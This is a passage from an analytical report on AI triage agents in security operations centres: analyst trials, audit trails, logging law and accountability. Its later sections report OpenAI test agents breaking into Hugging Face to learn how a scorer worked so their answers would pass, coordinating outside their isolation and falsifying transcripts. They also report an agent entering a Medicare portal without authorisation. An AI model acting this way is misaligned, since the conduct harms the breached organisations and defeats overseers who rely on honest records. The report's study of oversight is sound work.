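Experts had established which of the 93 emails were attacks, and the agent had classified them all correctly. Bono therefore had to plant errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing their rationales. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the rationale for a genuine one.

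Each analyst's queue contained 25 emails. Four attacks and 19 harmless emails had the right verdict, but the agent had apparently cleared one attack and flagged one harmless email. So 80% of the malicious verdicts and 95% of the benign ones were correct. Bono gave the Aware group these percentages as the agent's approximate accuracy.

| Email | Analysts' answer | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
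| Attack, rightly flagged by the agent | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Not malicious (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

The Aware group missed the wrongly cleared attack nearly three times as often as the Control group, which saw no verdict. Each analyst had only one such email, so about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 in the Control group. A standard calculation from these numbers gives a range of roughly 12 to 46 percentage points for the true difference.

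For wrongly flagged emails, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. But the same calculation allows for a true difference of up to 25 points, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. The Aware group did spend longer on malicious emails, at 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

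The order of the emails may also explain part of the result for cleared attacks. In the Aware group, the planted miss always came after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the Control group it could come anywhere. An analyst who has just read ten harmless emails may be tired or expect the next one to be harmless too. The Blind group's miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict, but Bono does not report it.

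The verdict, the rationale and the accuracy figures appeared together, so the trial cannot show which of them influenced the analysts. It also did not test confidence scores for individual emails, because the same 95% figure applied to every benign verdict.

The planted misses were attacks that the agent had recognised. Attacks that the agent misses in practice probably look more harmless, so analysts working without the agent might catch fewer of them than the 83% that the Control group caught.

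### The productivity gain

Microsoft's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as those without it. To calculate this figure, Bono assumed that the agent closes the emails it clears, as the product does. The analysts in the trial went through all 25 emails, but the calculation uses only their times and answers for the flagged ones. Bono also assumed that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of the emails in the queue are attacks. With the planted error rate and 20% attacks, the figure is 3.1 times.

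Bono compared the Aware and Blind groups and estimated that 83% of the gain came from analysts not having to review the cleared emails, and the other 17% from knowing about the agent and seeing its verdicts and explanations. Analysts could therefore get most of the benefit without seeing any verdict, explanation or accuracy figure.

The reported 77% improvement in accuracy also assumes an agent without errors. The figure refers to the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are attacks (precision) with the share of attacks caught (recall). If analysts see only real attacks, they cannot raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% by design.

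With the planted error rate, F1 still rose by 48%, but analysts caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% in the Control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to 4 points and was not statistically significant. Bono takes this to mean that the productivity gain does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest reduction.

### Whether the analysts were wrong to defer

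The analysts had good reasons to give the verdicts some weight, although missing 46% of the wrongly cleared attacks looks like automation bias. They knew that about 95% of benign verdicts were right. They also earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on how their accuracy and speed ranked against other participants'.

With these points, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1 / (1 + 4), so calling an email malicious gives the higher expected score when the probability of an attack is above 20%.

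After a benign verdict, the probability of an attack is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The 20% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The evidence in the email has to raise the odds by a factor of

(1/4) / (1/19) = 4.75

To overrule the agent, an analyst therefore needs evidence that is at least 4.75 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless email, among the emails the agent clears. An analyst in the Control group who correctly guessed that 20% of the emails were attacks would already be at the threshold, so any evidence that pointed towards an attack on balance would be enough.

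If an email contains a type of link that is three times as common in attacks as in legitimate emails, the Control analyst's estimate rises from 20% to 43% and the best answer is "malicious", while the Aware analyst's estimate rises from 5% to 14% and the best answer is "not malicious". If that email is the planted miss, the Aware analyst gets it wrong despite making the best decision on the information available.

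The group results also suggest that deferring to benign verdicts raised analysts' scores. On average, Aware analysts judged about four more of the 19 harmless emails correctly than the Control group did, which earned them about four points. They also missed the planted attack more often, which lost them an average of 0.29 × 4 = 1.2 points. The same behaviour would harm a SOC only if it considered a missed attack at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

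Some deference was therefore warranted, even though the analysts missed the attacks. The trial did not record what each analyst noticed, so it is unclear how much of the deference was over-reliance. Some may have seen a fake login page and still accepted the benign verdict, which would be over-reliance, while others may have checked carefully and found only weak signs of an attack.

However, points alone do not explain the analysts' behaviour. A malicious verdict was 80% likely to be right, so the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of an attack. To maximise their points, analysts should have overruled it only on evidence 16 times as likely in a harmless email as in a malicious one. They had more reason to defer to malicious verdicts than to benign ones, yet they shifted clearly towards the agent's view only when the verdict was benign.

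A score for each email could have helped them decide where to look harder. If a benign verdict has a probability s of being right, the evidence needed to overrule it under the trial's points is

s / (4 × (1 − s))

At 99%, that is evidence about 25 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless email. At 80%, the factor is 1, so the analyst should count every sign of an attack in full. This would work only if the agent were wrong more often at lower scores.

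### Closing cleared emails unseen

Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails the agent clears. He argues that analysts tend to agree with the agent about these emails, so the review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The objection to reviewing only the flagged emails is that nobody looks at the attacks the agent has missed. The Aware analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, even when shown a misleading verdict and rationale. They caught about 81% of all attacks by reviewing the whole queue, compared with the 70% they would have caught by reviewing only the flagged emails.

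The extra protection took a lot of time. At the trial's average of 1.8 minutes per harmless email, checking the 20 cleared emails took about 36 minutes and caught about half an attack on average, or one attack for every 67 minutes of work. Whether that time is well spent depends on what the missed emails can do, which might be anything from clumsily requesting gift cards to stealing an administrator's password.

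About 12% of the reported emails in Microsoft's sample were attacks, and Bono writes that catching 80% of attacks is close to what the company has measured internally for its agent. At those rates, about 120 of every 1,000 reported emails would be attacks, and the agent would close about 24 of those without anyone looking at them.

The trial suggests hiding the agent's verdict from analysts who recheck a random sample of the cleared emails, since the Control group caught 83% of the planted misses. But that group also called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, so a second person would have to confirm each apparent miss before the SOC counted it against the agent.

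### Comparing what analysts see

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did test a confidence display for each alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security judged simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation. They classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Everyone used four displays, with four alerts in each:

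- **Confidence** appeared as bars and colour gradients on a continuous scale.
- A **rationale** explained the recommendation in two or three sentences.
- A **counterfactual** described what would change the recommendation, for example if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying other values.
- The **hybrid** showed a confidence bar, and participants could open a rationale beneath it.

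| Display | Correct answers | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The hybrid's advantage was statistically significant over confidence alone but not over the counterfactual. When participants saw only a confidence display, many paid little attention to the details, and 42% said they glanced at the display but rarely looked further. One reason for the lower accuracy may be that a confidence bar gives people nothing to check.

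Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results cannot show whether a confidence score is better or worse than a recommendation alone. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was wrong. Participants may have done better with the hybrid because they caught more of the AI's mistakes, or because they accepted more of its correct advice.

The paper calls its trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust was justified. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, and that interfaces should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible.

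Each accuracy figure is based on 96 judgements, from 24 people who each judged four alerts per display. Rajhans therefore calls the design advice preliminary. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a larger experiment, with 15 practitioners and 25 people recruited from a university to stand in for analysts.

Another option is to show evidence without a recommendation. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that picks out the information most relevant to a network alert and shows how strongly each item counts for or against each possible type of attack. The user then classifies the alert. The researchers hoped this would keep people from passively accepting the AI's answer.

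Thirteen people classified 12 alerts each under three conditions. Only one of them had ever used an intrusion detection system.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only the assistant's selection | 86.5% | 142 s |
| The selection, with the option to add more | 65.4% | 183 s |

People were more accurate and faster with the selection, though their average trust in the AI's explanations was slightly lower. They made 52 judgements in each condition, and got 34 right with all the information and 45 right with the selection. But seven of the 11 additional right answers concerned harmless alerts that the underlying classifier tended to mistake for attacks. Nobody had judged these alerts correctly with all the information on screen.

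The gain disappeared when participants could add information. This condition always came last, so they may have been tired, and as novices they may not have known how to use the extra data. On the hard alerts, evidence from the full data could conflict with evidence from the selection, and participants then differed in which they followed.

The comparison shows that novices can do better with less information if the selection is good. It does not show that withholding a recommendation helps, because no condition included a recommendation. A SOC would still have to find out what happens when the selection omits the decisive item. In the Lisbon case, an assistant that selected the VPN match and the familiar laptop but omitted an older mailbox rule would lead the analyst towards "benign" without recommending that verdict.

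### What happens in working SOCs

Participants in an experiment have the explanation on the screen and time to read it, while analysts at work have a queue, their own habits and many other sources of information. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in the SOC of a multinational company. Two researchers joined the team and worked with its staff to build tools based on language models. The tools helped write log searches, find the causes of incidents and track down computers that had stopped reporting to the security system.

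Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They asked whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking the output took more effort than the tool saved. The staff's suggestions included a tool that would state an "X% chance" that an alert is a false positive, so there is some demand for scores.

This evidence comes from observations and conversations with 18 people, and the researchers had built the tools. The researchers did not measure how many errors the analysts' checks caught. One recent recruit reported using the root-cause tool at the start of an investigation to decide how to approach it. Someone who works this way sees the tool's account before forming an opinion, which makes an independent check harder.

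Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not make them more accurate. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues describe the tool in their original 2022 report, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. They added it to the systems of an 11-person team. A classifier labelled files as malicious or benign, and the tool ranked the features that contributed most to each label. The software recorded whether anyone opened the explanation.

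During the study, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the team promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation display for 2 of the 9 events before the new tool arrived, and the new display for 2 of the 8 events afterwards.

The finding about use is more convincing than the one about accuracy. Nyre-Yu and colleagues compared the analysts' decisions with the classifier's output, not with an independent check of what the files were. Someone opened an explanation in only four events, two before the change and two after. The analysts agreed with the classifier on 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite answer, with or without an explanation, so there was little room for any display to improve agreement.

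The problem was partly practical, because the explanation was in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. The analysts wanted to know whether a file was dangerous, and they could often find out faster from the file itself and other tools than from an explanation of the classifier's reasoning. The three people interviewed about maintaining the classifier were more interested in how it worked. All three felt the lack of a confidence figure, which the researchers call perhaps the most important information after the prediction itself.

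The most detailed record of analysts working with an agent comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues had earlier timed their own prototype. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026) compared the agent's draft reports with the final reports that six other analysts filed for 108 real tickets. Three of the analysts handled 100 of those tickets.

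Analysts used the agent much more after the researchers changed how it presented evidence. At first, the agent described its search results in text, and analysts ran it on only three tickets in four weeks. They hesitated to use even correct results because they could not tell real results from invented ones without repeating the search. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source's page, which the language model could not fabricate. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some screenshots in 90% of their reports.

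Other things changed in the same period, including the instructions for the agent's reports, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. Screenshots also confirm only that a source contained certain information. In one case, an alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background. The agent wrote as if that malware had been on the computer, although it had found no matching activity there. A genuine screenshot of the page would not have supported the claim. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

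Reusing the agent's text did not mean accepting its judgement. Analysts kept some or all of the text on 91% of the tickets, but the verdict on only 67%. How often they disagreed depended on the verdict:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | What the analysts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | Changed none to malicious |
| Uncertain | 40 | Closed 26 as benign and left 12 uncertain |
| Malicious | 30 | Closed 7 as benign |

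As in Microsoft's trial, analysts questioned malicious verdicts more readily than benign ones. This pattern alone is not evidence of over-reliance, because all 38 benign verdicts may have been right. Banstola and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the analysts chose which tickets to give to the agent. But if the agent missed an attack among the 38, the analyst who reviewed it did not change the verdict to "malicious".

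Analysts often had good reasons to be more confident than the agent. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of connection through a tunnelling service. The agent treated each one as unusual, but the analysts knew that students on a university network often set up such tunnels. None of the agent's tools could show how common these tunnels were on the network.

On 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Someone who later reads only the filed report would see a firm conclusion and no sign of that uncertainty. The analysts may have deleted the statement because they had local knowledge, as with the tunnels, or because they wanted a tidy report. To tell which, the SOC would have to keep the agent's draft with the final version and ask analysts to note what had resolved the uncertainty.

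## Whether transparency makes anyone accountable

When an analyst deletes an agent's statement of uncertainty from a report, later readers have less to question. But even a complete report makes nobody accountable unless someone has the right to ask about it, can understand the answers and can act on them. Whether an audit trail makes someone answerable, as the vendors claim, therefore depends on people and institutions outside the trail.

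### From a record to an account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, customer, regulator, parliament or court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

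An agent is a poor candidate for the actor. A company can retrain it or switch it off, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose. Its rationale for the Lisbon verdict is evidence that a forum can use, while the account has to come from the people and companies that put it in charge of the alert. If the Singapore sign-in was an intruder, several of them may have something to explain:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
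|---|---|---|---|
| SOC manager | The company's security chief | Letting the agent close alerts at 90% | Loss of authority over the threshold |
| The agent's vendor | The company that uses the agent | A mailbox search that missed older rules | A refund or a lost contract |
| The company | Customers and regulators | The data the intruder read | Compensation or a fine |

Ojewale and colleagues compare AI development to a supply chain in which many organisations contribute parts and none sees the whole. They argue that a shared, dated record of changes and approvals would make it easier to establish who is responsible for a failure. For such a record to make anyone accountable, five things have to be true:

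1. The record is sound.
2. A forum may see it.
3. The forum can understand it.
4. The forum has a standard by which to judge the conduct.
5. Consequences follow from the judgement.

A record that fails one of these tests may still help engineers repair the agent.

Audit trails can fail through ordinary faults as well as tampering. In an incident report, OpenAI (2026) explains that a missing setting caused its programming platform to drop some audit log entries after a reorganisation that began in November 2025. A second fault had disrupted monitoring of those logs, and OpenAI opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

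### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs from AI systems that it classes as "high-risk". It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring its operation |
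| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

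Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. For other systems, it does not specify whether a log must contain each query, the rationale or the confidence score.

Most SOC agents probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity and water supply. But according to recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. An agent that triages a power company's alerts is therefore unlikely to be high-risk on this ground, even though a missed intrusion could cut off the electricity.

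The most likely exception is an agent that monitors employees, because the list also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. That might include an agent that scores staff for signs of data theft. The Lisbon agent probably would not qualify, because it looks for intruders in an employee's account, but it could if the company intended to use its verdicts in disciplinary decisions.

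These articles do not yet apply even to an agent that qualifies. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

Other laws can require logs of what an agent does. EU rules from 2024 under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, require some digital businesses to log privileged access and events from security tools. The rules cover cloud providers and companies that run security for others. An agent that disables accounts for such a company would normally leave entries in those logs, but the rules do not require the company to record the agent's reasons or confidence score.

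A duty to keep a log also does not give outsiders a right to read it. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, national authorities can request a high-risk system's logs from its provider. The Act gives no similar right to an employee the agent locks out, or to a customer whose data an intruder copies. Article 86 entitles people affected by some high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role, but not to the log. A customer who wants to inspect an ordinary SOC agent's log usually has to negotiate that right in the contract.

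### What the Hugging Face records established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were not SOC agents, but the case is a rare test of what outsiders can learn from a very full record, which they saw because OpenAI invited them.

OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done for about a week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster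 response.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning text.

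The records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. In several large projects, some agents assigned work to others and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis by Hugging Face that counted about 17,600 automated actions, and describes the goal as stealing the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents had already found a way to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate. An investigator could use Hugging Face's logs to see what the agents did on its systems,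 but needed the agents' messages and reasoning to work out why.

To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

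Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. The agents were interested in altering the transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not set up that check. An agent may therefore have a reason to falsify an audit trail if it expects the record to affect its result.

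### Who could read the records, and on what terms

METR had earlier proposed what independent investigators should receive after a serious incident. A comparison of that proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access in this case shows where an invitation falls short:

| What METR had proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
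| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already published, and OpenAI had requested the other. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The report can therefore establish much about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI was careful enough.

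OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed up to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

The investigators' questions improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected by a simpler search for use of the board. The two sets partly overlapped.

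The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. That would have meant about 72 per person per day, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

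GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A SOC faces the same problem if it uses one copy of a model to review another copy's audit trail.

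An investigator who depends on a company's invitation may also be reluctant to offend it. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits, but acknowledges in its report that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. It says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its factual conclusions. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but METR still depends on the companies it investigates.

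Forlini criticizes OpenAI's own report for omitting the exact prompt that the agents received and for being less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from that company's systems. METR, an outside investigator, supplies some of the missing detail by explaining that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified vulnerability for each task.

In Bovens's terms, METR and Redwood were not a full forum. They could ask questions and publish the answers, but they had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards and had no power to penalise it. Bodies that do have such powers can use their report as evidence.

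### The Medicare portal

A parliament questioned OpenAI about an incident that happened before the Hugging Face attack. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent on a question about medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

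Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
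| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI had records of the agent's run and Services Australia had its own logs, but for weeks nobody used either to identify the break-in. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past runs, which began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia started investigating only after it saw OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

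Once Services Australia knew what to look for, it searched its own logs for any sign that the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. Comparing independent records in this way can reveal an omission, but the search took place three months after the event.

Outsiders found a third source of evidence in the public reports of a free web-scanning service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, used these reports to trace agents' activity on other sites. Agents had looked for weaknesses in three of the sites, including one belonging to an Australian health statistics agency. Transluce found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public data, but warned that its evidence was incomplete because the service's users can keep their scans private.

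Few customers, regulators or parliaments could pay for a search of all OpenAI's records, so they depend on the company to find and report its own incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. By then, it had notified more than 100 organisations.

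At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if the company had not emailed the agency. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and described new measures, including immediate notification of those affected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

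The exchange met most of Bovens's definition. An actor explained its conduct to a forum, which questioned and criticised it, but the consequences were still uncertain. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate for AI agents. At the time of the hearing, the government was also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

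An audit trail that ends when the agent stops would have been little use for judging the delay, which required records of what people knew and when. The government's records became public because a senator requested them. They show that Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low" and that news of it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

### Judging a decision after the fact

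A forum also needs a standard for deciding whether someone acted badly, because a missed attack alone does not show that anyone did. If a SOC closes 100 alerts like the Lisbon one, each with an 8% chance of being an attack, it should expect to miss about eight attacks even if the scores are accurate and the policy is sensible.

Someone who already knows that the Singapore sign-in was an intruder may see the 8% as a warning that the SOC ignored. To guard against this hindsight bias, a forum can ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the SOC knew at the time. It could check whether the manager had given reasons for the 90% threshold, whether anyone had tested the agent on identity alerts, and whether analysts were rechecking a sample of its closures. A good audit trail contains evidence on each of these points, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as enough.

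Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum rate of missed attacks. Contracts can be more precise. For example, a company could require its vendor to catch at least 95% of planted attacks and to explain any result below that. Each party would then know, before anything went wrong, what it had to answer for.

### Transparency as reassurance

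Some critics argue that transparency can replace accountability instead of producing it. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked organisations' systems of control rather than their work. Organisations responded by producing what auditors could check, and the resulting audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassured people whether or not the work had improved.

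A SOC could easily pass this kind of audit. The auditor confirms that the agent logs every tool call, that the fingerprints match and that the SOC keeps its logs for six months. The certificate reassures the board and customers, although nobody has checked whether the agent's closures were right.

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. These include three problems with disclosure: (1) it achieves little when its recipients have no power to act on it, (2) an organisation can hide something important by releasing too much, and (3) people can see inside a system without understanding it. The Hugging Face transcripts are an example of the third, since even expert investigators with the raw text needed an unreliable model to read most of it. The paper recommends examining the whole arrangement of people and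 technology rather than only the inside of the algorithm.

Experiments with empty explanations suggest why transparency can feel sufficient. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, an experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her or him go first. Some heard no reason, some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and others heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"):

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
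|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour but had no effect for the large one. People seem to have paid attention to what the reason said when the request was larger. If the same applies in a SOC, an analyst is most likely to accept an empty rationale for a routine alert, where approving a closure seems harmless.

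In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied users of software that recommended food. Those who saw explanations without useful information reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. The study had only 30 participants in three groups and measured trust rather than decisions, so it is weak evidence about how analysts would act. But it shows that a user's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor test of whether the explanation contains useful information.

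A record can also direct blame at the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She argues that accounts of the crash paid more attention to the pilots' errors than to the automation that had shaped their skills and their situation.

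When an AI agent in a security operations center (SOC) makes an error, the human closest to it is the analyst who clicked "approve". The audit trail records the analyst's name and the time of the click, but the reasons for the agent's error may be missing or hard to read. In Microsoft's phishing trial, accepting a verdict that an email was benign was often sensible given the available evidence, yet an audit trail would record every phishing email missed this way as the analyst's own decision.

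An analyst who has to approve 120 closures an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is too short to repeat even a few of the agent's searches. If the audit trail also records the length of the queue and who set the staffing level, an oversight body can ask whether the approval was a real check. Without those entries, the analyst's approval mainly protects the manager and the vendor from blame.

### When people expect to answer for their accuracy

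There is also evidence that accountability can make people check automated advice more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem the aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow a wrong instruction when more reliable instruments contradicted it.

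Both errors have equivalents in a SOC. An analyst can overlook an old mailbox rule because the agent does not mention it, or disable an account on the agent's advice although the VPN server's log shows a legitimate connection. The experiment suggests that analysts would make fewer such mistakes if they expected to be held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. It gives no reason to expect the same benefit if they are accountable only for how many alerts they close per hour.

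In an earlier experiment, however, Mosier and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A new accountability rule may therefore change little among professionals who already have strong habits.

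How a forum asks its questions also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify the decision to someone whose preference they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how they reached the decision instead of looking only at the result.

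A SOC could create these conditions by telling analysts that a reviewer will pick some of their cases at random and ask what evidence they relied on. The reviewer should include correct decisions as well as mistakes and should not reveal a preferred verdict beforehand. Expecting these questions gives analysts a reason to check the evidence, which an unread audit trail does not. This use of the trail answers part of the criticism, because the reviewer needs it to see what the analyst had on screen and which results they opened.

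Badly designed consequences could produce a different problem. If a SOC punishes analysts for missed attacks but never for false alarms, the safest choice for an analyst is to escalate nearly everything, even if that delays the investigation of real attacks.

These experiments measured errors, trust or whether people agreed to a request, not accountability itself. No published study appears to have tested whether AI audit trails affect accountability, for example by comparing what happens after similar failures with and without a trail.

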